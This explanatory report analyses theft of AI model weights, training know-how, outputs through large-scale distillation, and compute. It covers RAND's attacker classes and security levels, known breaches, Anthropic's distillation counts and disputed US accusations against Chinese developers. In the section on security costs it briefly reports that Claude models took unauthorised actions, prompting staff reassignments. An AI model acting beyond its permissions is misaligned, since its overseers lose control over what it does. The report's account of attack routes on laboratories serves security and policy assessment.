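# Theft of AI computing power and model weights, and how it shifts power between states and firms

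## What can be stolen, and why it bears on power

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on trained models and the computing power used to train and run them, and both can be taken without permission. In the past few years, an employee of Google and an intruder at OpenAI, two leading American developers, have taken confidential technical material. Smugglers have moved advanced chips past US export controls. American developers also accuse Chinese competitors of copying their models' abilities by asking those models millions of questions.

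Most of the public record of these cases comes from the US government and US companies, which both have a stake in how lawmakers respond. The record seldom shows how much the taker gained, which depends on what was taken and what the taker already had.

### How a model is made

A current AI model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A finished model is essentially a file of these weights. The developer produces the file by training the network on billions or trillions of examples, using an algorithm that measures the error in each output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

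The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, divides training into two stages. Pre-training gives the model a broad base of information and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training refines the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers, and needs less computing power but more human labour. Both stages use data, methods and computing power, which the industry calls "compute".

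Inference means running the finished model. Every answer uses compute, so the amount needed grows with the number of users. "Reasoning" models need more compute per answer because they work through many intermediate steps first.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a simple way to price a training run. They divide the arithmetic operations in the run by the number that one chip really performs in an hour, and multiply by the hourly rent:

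cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For the H800, a chip from the American designer Nvidia, they use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, utilisation of 15 to 35 percent in pre-training, and a rent of $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25 percent utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 11 million chip-hours and cost about $22 million. Ten thousand chips would finish it in about 47 days.

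The final training run is only the last step in developing a model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and less than a tenth of it on the final runs of the models it released. The rest went to other work, including experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated from press reports of company projections that Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Someone who stole Anthropic's weights would have avoided much of the research expense, but would still have needed chips for inference to serve the same customers.

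### Four targets

A taker can aim at the weights, the know-how behind them, the model's outputs, or compute.

According to Toner's 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, the weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, so copying them out of a company's network is difficult but possible. Toner leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, retrain it for other purposes or strip out its safeguards. For this reason, RAND, an American research institute, called weights the crown jewels of an AI organisation in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft.

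Know-how covers the unpublished methods, designs and practical experience that go into building models. One measure of its value is the compute it saves. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* reports that, for language models between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs eight times the compute for the same result. A secret may fit in a single sentence, as Toner notes, and it can leave in a message or in the memory of a researcher who changes jobs. The intruder who breached OpenAI in 2023 took details of how the company develops its technology from its internal communication channels.

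Chip designs are a kind of know-how, and private training data is similar. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

Outputs are the answers a model gives its users. A competitor can collect them in bulk and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Developers routinely do this with their own models; Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models that way. Distilling a rival's model can shorten or replace some stages of training, but Toner stresses that it cannot copy the whole model. Public information does not show how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Toner thinks it unlikely to be the main reason they are so close behind, and warns against assuming that Chinese advances come only from theft.

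Compute can be taken in two ways. An intruder can hijack it by breaking into a data centre or a customer's cloud account and running jobs there, or a buyer can use smugglers to get chips that export rules bar it from buying.

### What the owner loses, and whether anyone can undo it

Ordinary theft deprives the owner of the thing. Most theft in AI does not, because a copy leaves the original where it was.

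| What the taker gets | What the owner loses | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Exclusive use; the original still runs | No. Nobody can show that every copy is gone |
| Know-how | Exclusive use | No, though methods go out of date |
| Outputs | Some of its lead; it may even have collected its usual fees | Not for answers already collected. The provider can close the accounts |
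| Hijacked compute | The use of the chips while the intrusion lasts | Yes, from the moment the owner evicts the intruder. The lost hours do not come back |
| Smuggled chips | Nothing, if the seller has had its price | In principle, by seizing the chips |

Theft of weights or know-how weakens the owner's competitive position, because the owner keeps its capabilities but somebody else now has them too. Chip smuggling harms the state whose licence rules were meant to keep the chips from a rival, and the manufacturer may have made a profit.

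The closest evidence on whether stolen weights can be recalled comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosting sites can take such a model down, but no one can withdraw the copies already made. Unlike a developer who publishes weights, a thief who wants an advantage over third parties has a reason to keep the file secret, so the number of holders may rise by only one. If the thief later publishes the file, the owner immediately loses its lead over everyone.

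Reversible takings can also leave permanent results. An intruder who trains a model on hijacked chips keeps the model after losing the chips.

### Theft, diversion, breach and purchase

Ordinary speech tends to call all of these theft. The law does not, and the differences decide which remedies are available.

In January 2026 Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act. He had systematically copied confidential files while working at Google in 2022 and 2023. Toner told the senators that much of the material concerned Google's own AI chips.

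Chip diversion means sending export-controlled chips to a buyer or country that the licence rules forbid. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The shipments were illegal because of where the chips were going, which the network hid with false shipping papers.

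In early 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that it judged to be attempts at distillation. It said this broke its terms of service, which forbid training a competing model in this way. Breaking those terms would be a breach of contract, but whether such harvesting is also theft of a trade secret remains open. An analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries articles by law firms, finds that weights and training methods comfortably qualify as trade secrets under US law. Answers from a service open to the public are a harder case, and collecting them may only be a new form of reverse engineering.

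Buying compute lawfully is the usual way to get it, and involves the largest sums. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that between May and October 2026 Anthropic signed deals with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. That is about 750 times the value of the chips in the smuggling case. One prosecuted network is a poor guide to the whole illegal trade, but anyone who counts only illegal routes could easily miss most of the compute a rival has gained.

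### When a gain becomes a power shift

A power shift is a change in what one actor could win from another by force, pressure or competition. A thief can benefit from a theft without gaining power over anyone. For example, a hospital that used a stolen model to read its scans would be better off, but its country's rivals might be no weaker.

A shift in power between firms would show in their market share, prices and ability to pay for the next model. Theft probably takes longest to affect the ability to pay, which matters most for who leads later. A developer pays for research before it sells anything and recovers that money by charging more than it spends on inference. A competitor that stole the weights has far less to recover and can charge less.

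Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to Forlini. If a cheap copy had forced it to halve its prices with no gain in sales, the remaining $5.8 billion would have left only $0.2 billion after compute for staff and all other costs. The company's October prospectus also listed at least $542 billion in commitments to future compute and infrastructure, which a fall in prices would not reduce. A free model would also help a follower with little revenue to spend on developing its own. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

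States gain or lose power through economic growth, military capability and the leverage that comes from controlling access to AI. A country that uses AI through foreign providers depends on them and on the governments that regulate them. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that falling prices do not end that dependence. Running a copy of the weights on domestic chips does weaken it. A theft can therefore reduce the influence of the developer's home government even if the developer loses no sales. A sudden shift in power may also unsettle bargains between rival states, since a state that will be stronger later cannot easily bind itself to today's terms (the commitment problem).

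### What the taker must already have

Stolen AI technology gives a thief power only if the thief also has the means to use it. Model weights can't be run without chips, and chips are unevenly spread, with roughly three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI clusters in the United States. Gomes points out that countries relying on other people's models may be able to run a model but not train its successor, and the same is true of thieves. Stolen chip designs are of limited use without access to a leading-edge factory, and Toner observes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, operates the overwhelming majority of those.

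Stolen know-how lets the taker get more out of the compute it already owns, so it is worth more to those with more compute. A method that halves the cost of training saves $5 million for a laboratory that would have spent $10 million, and $500 million for one that would have spent $1 billion. In theory, know-how should also let a follower skip experiments and put more of its budget into final runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in two Chinese developers and found that final runs took 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, against 9.6 percent at OpenAI. MiniMax's share fits the theory, but Z.ai's does not clearly fit, and they regard three companies as too few to settle the matter.

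Model outputs are useful only to someone who can train a model on them. Anthropic claims that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but cannot make them equal, and that their limited supply of chips holds them back. Anthropic competes with these developers and wants a crackdown on distillation, so its claim needs independent support.

If this is right, a theft shifts power most when the thief is a close rival that is missing one component and already has everything else it needs. A small group with a few rented servers might do serious harm with a stolen model but could hardly use it to take over a market or equip an army.

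### The questions an assessor must answer

Five questions follow, and their order matters because each answer narrows the next.

1. What did the taker get? A full set of weights, a training method, a store of outputs and a shipment of chips call for different estimates. So does the legal route, because a buyer can often repeat a purchase and a thief may get only one chance.
2. What can the taker run? The answer depends on the chips, electricity and skilled staff available, and on whether the aim is to use the model or to train a better one.
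3. For how long does the advantage last? Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. After roughly that time, a stolen copy of a released model offers little that the taker could not have downloaded free. A model stolen before its release would keep its value for longer.
4. Against whom does it count? The developer may lose customers while its government loses nothing, or the reverse. Third countries may gain from cheaper AI.
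5. How will the others respond? The owner can improve its security or bring out a better model sooner, and its government can prosecute or tighten export rules. Some responses cancel part of the taker's gain. Others, such as an export ban that costs domestic firms their foreign customers, can add to the owner's losses.

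## Judging whether weights or know-how could be taken

To judge whether someone could have stolen a model, an assessor has to consider the thief's abilities and the owner's defences together. A laboratory may be safe from almost every criminal but still vulnerable to a determined state.

### Classes of attacker and levels of security

RAND built a scale for judging the risk of theft in 2024, after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and national security agencies. It sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources and skill behind them. Each class includes the capabilities of the classes below it. There are five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, and each includes the measures of the levels below it.

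| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Typical attackers | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyists, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks (OC2) | Individual professionals, and capable groups on low-priority jobs | Weights on servers only, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
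| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Far fewer people with access, software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions (OC4) | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
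| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | The same states, on the few targets they care about most | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The classes describe operations, not organisations. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they run only a handful at OC5. An assessor therefore needs to consider both how badly a state wants a particular model and how skilled its hackers are. The definitions of the security levels are also more cautious at SL5. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the matching class of attack, while a system at SL5 need only be one that someone could plausibly claim would thwart most OC5 attacks.

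The experts scored how feasible 38 methods of attack would be for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. RAND used these scores to place each countermeasure at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it blocks. Eight methods were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them.

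The scores refer to a single operation, and a patient attacker can try again. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attacker with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt would have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts were independent. Real attempts are not, since defenders learn from the ones they detect, but even a low chance per attempt can leave a serious risk of theft when an attacker can keep trying for years.

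RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the highest levels, so those levels are best read as informed estimates. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### Ways in

RAND's 38 methods fall into nine groups, which reduce to four broad routes.

Network intrusion is the most familiar way to steal weights. The attacker exploits a software flaw or uses an employee's stolen credentials, then works towards the systems that hold the weights. The experts largely agreed on how feasible this is. States have an advantage because they can collect flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about and reuse them against many targets.

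Insiders already have some of the access that an outsider would have to gain. They may act for themselves, or an attacker may bribe, blackmail or plant them. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. SL2 does not cover this risk at all, and RAND considers insiders one of the biggest dangers to a system at that level.

A weakness at any supplier of software, equipment, cloud servers or data can become a weakness at the laboratory. Physical attacks range from tampering with a device to an armed break-in or a military takeover of the site. A takeover is a reasonable risk to consider before putting a frontier model in a data centre in an unstable region, though it seems far-fetched for an office in San Francisco. RAND also warns that a company will find it much harder to protect its weights if its own country's intelligence services are willing to act against domestic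 firms.

Strong protection on one route does not make up for weak protection on another. If a laboratory isolates its main copy of the weights but an engineer leaves a second copy on an ordinary server, a thief will target the second copy.

### Matching the thief to the target

Weights are easier to guard than know-how. Staff use the weights constantly but seldom need to read the whole file, so a company can have them run the model through an interface that doesn't expose the weights. The file's size also makes unauthorised copying easier to notice. A model's architecture, by contrast, takes little information to describe, and many researchers and engineers need to know it for their work.

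A laboratory can therefore have SL3 protection for its weights and much less for its methods. One dishonest employee may be able to steal a training method. Stealing well-guarded weights would probably require either one of the few people with privileged access or a capable organisation with enough time.

Motive also helps identify the likely thieves. Criminals usually want something they can sell or use for extortion. A rival developer gains most from know-how, since it has its own chips and models to apply it to. A state might want either weights or know-how, and it can wait. Large states and the firms they support are the thieves most able to turn a stolen model into power, and they can also mount the strongest attacks. SL4 is therefore the lowest security level of much interest to an assessor concerned with power between states.

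### Where laboratories stand

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of the measures it requires might take years to put in place, and achieving all of them would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND also believed that nobody could use off-the-shelf products and standard practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

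The newer evidence is mostly indirect. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank the field's most important needs. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first. Confidential computing, which protects data inside special hardware while a processor is working on it, ranked fourth, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights ranked eighth. RAND had recommended both technologies in 2024, so two years later important parts of a system secure against states still needed work. Protocols for auditing the security of AI companies ranked seventh, which suggests that outsiders still lack a settled way to check a company's claims about its own security.

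Gekker and colleagues conclude that laboratories face state threats that no company can address alone, and that governments should help pay for measures that a company cannot justify commercially. Three of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells security assessments to AI laboratories, and they disclose that it could profit from the recommendations. Two of the team also worked on RAND's 2024 report, so their work is not a fully independent check on that report.

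Anthropic also admitted in November 2026 that its next generation of models would require better security than it then had. On this evidence, it is reasonable to assume that no leading laboratory can reliably stop a top-priority operation by a major state. It is much less clear whether any of them can stop a routine state operation.

### The public record

The known cases involve know-how, data and software much more often than weights.

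**OpenAI, 2023.** The intruder took technical details from employees' internal messages but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted in January 2026, had legitimate access to confidential files. According to US prosecutors, in 2022 and 2023 he copied material into a note-taking application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He took more than a thousand files this way while forming ties with two Chinese technology companies. The files described Google's AI chips and the hardware and software that join them into large computing clusters. The trade secrets in the case did not include the weights of a Google model. Ding needed no hacking skill, and he would rank as OC3 on RAND's scale only because he was an insider.

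In 2026, hackers stole from Mercor, a supplier of training data rather than a model developer. Material from such a supplier can help a competitor see which skills the leading developers are trying to teach their models, and perhaps imitate the training, but it does not contain the finished models.

In 2026, Anthropic accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a public release of the software. Competitors could study the code to learn how Anthropic engineered the tool to give Claude instructions and let it work with a user's files. The release did not include the model's weights.

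By 2024 RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps two, whose weights had leaked irreversibly. Meta had given the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and a copy soon appeared online. In early 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. Both companies had already shared the weights with outsiders, so these leaks are weak evidence about how hard it is to break into a laboratory.

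The *International AI Safety Report* had found no confirmed theft of weights by December 2025. The closest case since then is a breach at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and trains models for other businesses. In early October 2026, intruders used stolen internal credentials to enter customer accounts. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the intruders got into Fireworks' development machines later that month through an outside cloud provider.

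Fireworks eventually acknowledged that the intrusion had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026) specifies that the intruders gained access to unfinished weights. The group was after money and apparently aimed mainly to resell access to language models. This is a confirmed compromise of some weights, but not the theft of a frontier model. No frontier developer appears to have confirmed such a theft by early December 2026.

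### Why the lack of a confirmed theft proves little

A laboratory may not notice that someone has copied its weights, because the originals stay in place and work as before. The only signs may be an odd log entry or an unexplained data transfer, and a skilled intruder will try to hide both.

A victim that notices a breach has reasons to keep quiet. An announcement could frighten customers and investors, invite lawsuits and reveal to the intruder what the defenders have seen. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 breach that April, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, when *The New York Times* reported it. The thief also has reasons to keep quiet, because publicity would prompt the owner to close the way in and would end any advantage that depends on secrecy.

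Even a company that reports promptly may be wrong at first. 杨 writes that Fireworks' first public notice, on 9 October, gave no sign that customer models had leaked. Fireworks mentioned unfinished weights in an update a month later, after outside investigators had examined the systems. State attacks often take much longer to come to light. RAND found that most advanced intruders stay hidden for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

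A short calculation shows how much weight silence can bear. Let *p* be the probability of a theft before considering the silence, and *d* the probability that a theft would have become public by now. Then

P(theft, given silence) = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor puts the chance that a frontier model has been stolen at 20 percent before considering that no theft has been reported. If nine in ten thefts would have become public, the lack of reports lowers the estimate to about 2 percent. If only one in ten would have, it falls to about 18 percent. Criminals who demand a ransom or sell what they steal are closer to the first case, and intelligence services are closer to the second. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that no criminal has stolen and sold a frontier model, but poor evidence about whether a state has stolen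 one.

If Chinese developers ran the large distillation campaigns that Anthropic alleges, they probably did not have Claude's weights at the time, since a firm with the weights could generate as many outputs as its chips allowed without opening thousands of accounts. An intelligence service could still have a copy that it has not shared with industry.

### What better guarding costs

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. In the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he says the main reasons were to improve the security of the weights and alignment, the work of making the model behave as its developers intend. He adds that no incident or suspected incident prompted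 the delay.

Protecting weights also takes staff time. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees away from frontier work. A larger reassignment came earlier in the year, after Claude models took unauthorised actions. About 150 product engineers moved to the security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026). Neither move was solely about theft, so not all of this staff time can be attributed to protecting weights.

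Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, about 23 percent of a six-month lead, and about 12 percent of a twelve-month lead.

These figures allow a rough test of whether such a delay is worthwhile. Assume that a theft would wipe out the whole lead and that the lead is all that matters. The delay then pays for itself if

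reduction in the probability of theft > length of delay ÷ length of lead

To justify six weeks of work, a company with a six-month lead would have to cut the chance of theft by at least 23 percentage points, and one with a twelve-month lead by at least 12. That is a demanding standard for security alone, and it is too strict because better defences also protect later models, the same weeks are used for alignment work, and a stolen model can do harm unrelated to the company's lead. But a thief without enough chips would not wipe out the whole lead, which makes the required reduction larger.

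Some readers doubt that the delay set Anthropic back much. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a public pretence. Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing the original schedule. Six weeks is also far too short to reach SL5 if RAND is right that some SL5 measures take years. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

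The higher security levels slow down everyday work. RAND expects SL4 to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than SL3, and its experts argued most about the measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some wanted to cut the number of people with authorised access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about capping the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some thought a cap would be a very useful defence with little effect on legitimate use, while others thought it would be ineffective and do severe harm.

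RAND's security level 3 includes a programme to detect insider threats, and level 4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity. Vetting new hires takes time, and good candidates may accept another offer first. A company that screened people by nationality would also turn away many honest researchers and could still hire dishonest ones. Those it rejected or drove out might take their skills to a competitor, which would work against the policy's aim of keeping know-how in. Controls on what each person can copy avoid much of this problem because they apply to everyone and don't require guessing who is loyal.

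Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what Johnson calls "employee-like access" to its models. Each evaluator is another person an attacker could deceive or recruit. But without them, the public would have to rely on the company's own account of its models, including how well it guards them.

Protecting weights conflicts little with outside evaluation, because evaluators mostly need to question a model, test it and sometimes examine its internal workings, and seldom need a copy. RAND argues that restricted interfaces can ease the trade-off between security and productivity for employees, and the same tools would work for evaluators. Secrecy about the defences is harder to reconcile with scrutiny. SL4 calls for a company to restrict sensitive details of how it protects its weights, which helps against spies but prevents the public from checking those protections.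 Inspectors with suitable clearance could examine the details and publish only a verdict.

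## Judging how much is gained by training on a rival's outputs

A competitor that cannot reach a model's weights may still distil the model by training on its answers. American companies and officials have accused at least eight Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. The evidence that it happened is fairly good for several of them, but the evidence about how much they gained is much weaker.

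### How one model learns from another

A developer training a new model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher) first prepares prompts in the area it wants to improve, such as programming. It sends them to the teacher and saves the replies. If it can, it also saves the teacher's reasoning, the steps between the question and the answer. It then discards poor replies and trains the student to predict the text it kept, piece by piece. This adjusts the student's weights until it tends to answer as the teacher did. Developers call this training step supervised fine-tuning.

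Training on a rival model's reasoning can improve a model far more than training on answers alone. In an experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small open-weight model scored 3 percent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, after training on questions and answers. After training on reasoning from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, it scored between 52 and 55 percent. On MATH, a harder set, the improvement was much smaller, from 11 percent to between 12 and 16 percent. The GSM8K gain may overstate how much arithmetic the model learned, because the untrained model scored below 1 percent, perhaps partly because it did not format its answers as expected.

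A teacher model can also help less directly. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes developers using a rival's model to invent training tasks, remove errors from existing data and grade the student's attempts.

None of this transfers the original model. The student is trained only on the teacher's responses to the chosen prompts, and may learn little about anything else. In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers developed in 2015, the student also learned the probabilities the teacher assigned to different possible outputs. Commercial services do not reveal enough for that, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects analysis by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, which builds open models.

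The developer must also pre-train a capable student before fine-tuning can do much for it. After fine-tuning, the student goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and training rewards its successes. Lambert points out that the student must generate these attempts itself, which takes most of the compute at this stage. Distillation can therefore replace some of the work of collecting data and teaching the student good initial behavior, but the developer still has to pay for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

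Smaller models also retain less of the ability of the model they learn from. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a smaller model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent.

### What Anthropic counted

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) divides the 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its reply, among three firms. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven firms.

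| Developer | February account | September account |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
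| SenseTime | Not named | No count; bought transcripts from resellers |

Anthropic identified who was behind the February campaigns from network addresses, account data and technical infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary customer use. The February announcement describes this evidence but does not include the logs, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic's reading of them.

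Other American developers have reported similar activity. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts without naming the firm behind it. These companies have separate records, but all would benefit from action against Chinese competitors.

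The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, but they don't measure training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as their own models' work. It says they saved at least some of those replies for training. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research systems. The counts could also leave out some training data, because Anthropic can count only the traffic it detects.

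The counts also don't give a reliable growth rate. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges since April, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. The later figure of 151 million covers a different but overlapping period. The increase could come from heavier use or from accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba only later.

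To compare such counts with a training set, an assessor has to convert them into tokens, the short pieces of text that models process:

tokens collected = exchanges × tokens per exchange

Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that the February campaigns yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all of them for MiniMax and Moonshot. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's model, had 20 billion tokens. Lambert concluded that the campaigns' total could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect.

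That second judgement is less certain. At the same rate, DeepSeek would have collected between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1 into another model. The content of DeepSeek's prompts matters more than the total number of tokens. DeepSeek used some prompts to collect reasoning, but used others to have Claude grade answers or rewrite politically sensitive questions so that they would pass Chinese censorship.

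### The accusation over Kimi K3

On 15 July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights that attracted wide attention for its performance in coding and reasoning. A week later Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time. Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs were used to train K3.

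Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in a record 15 days, since Fable had become public on 1 July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes researchers who called the accusations reckless and denied that distillation is theft of intellectual property. Whether distillation is theft is a separate question from how much it helps.

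Two weeks is far too short to pre-train a model of K3's size, though a late round of fine-tuning might fit. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert judges that Fable probably had no effect on K3. Anthropic's September account gives the White House little support, because the only distillation case involving Fable that it describes was an attempt by Z.ai. Moonshot could still have bought Fable transcripts from a reseller.

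Xian's reply does not cover older models. Anthropic had already counted 3.4 million Moonshot exchanges with Claude by February. K3 quite plausibly learned something from Claude, even if it learned nothing from Fable.

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House account. If the chip accusation is true, it weakens the case that distillation explains K3's performance, because the extra chips would account for part of it.

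### The September advisory and its dates

In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said that the firms had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They called distillation the "critical core" of the firms' model development.

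The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of effort but don't measure the effect on the finished models. Billions of tokens is also small compared with the trillions of words in a pre-training set, although carefully chosen examples can be much more useful than ordinary web text.

The section on DeepSeek has a problem with its dates. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve supposed teachers came out after that:

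- Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, and the Gemini 2.5 previews and Claude Sonnet 4 followed in the spring.
- Grok 4 came out in July, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, well after the period the agencies give.

DeepSeek kept both names for later versions, and the agencies may have meant those. It updated R1 in May 2025 and released new versions of V3 until December. But even the May version of R1 came out before four of the listed teachers did. The list therefore can't explain the original R1, which became famous for its low reported cost.

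The Moonshot list has a different weakness because it includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI published that model's weights under a permissive licence, so anyone could have run it and collected its outputs without a fraudulent account.

These errors are a reason to want more support before accepting any particular pairing of teacher and student in the advisory, such as the claim that Moonshot used "significant" Fable data for K3. They do not clear DeepSeek, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o were both available before R1, and OpenAI's complaint is separate evidence.

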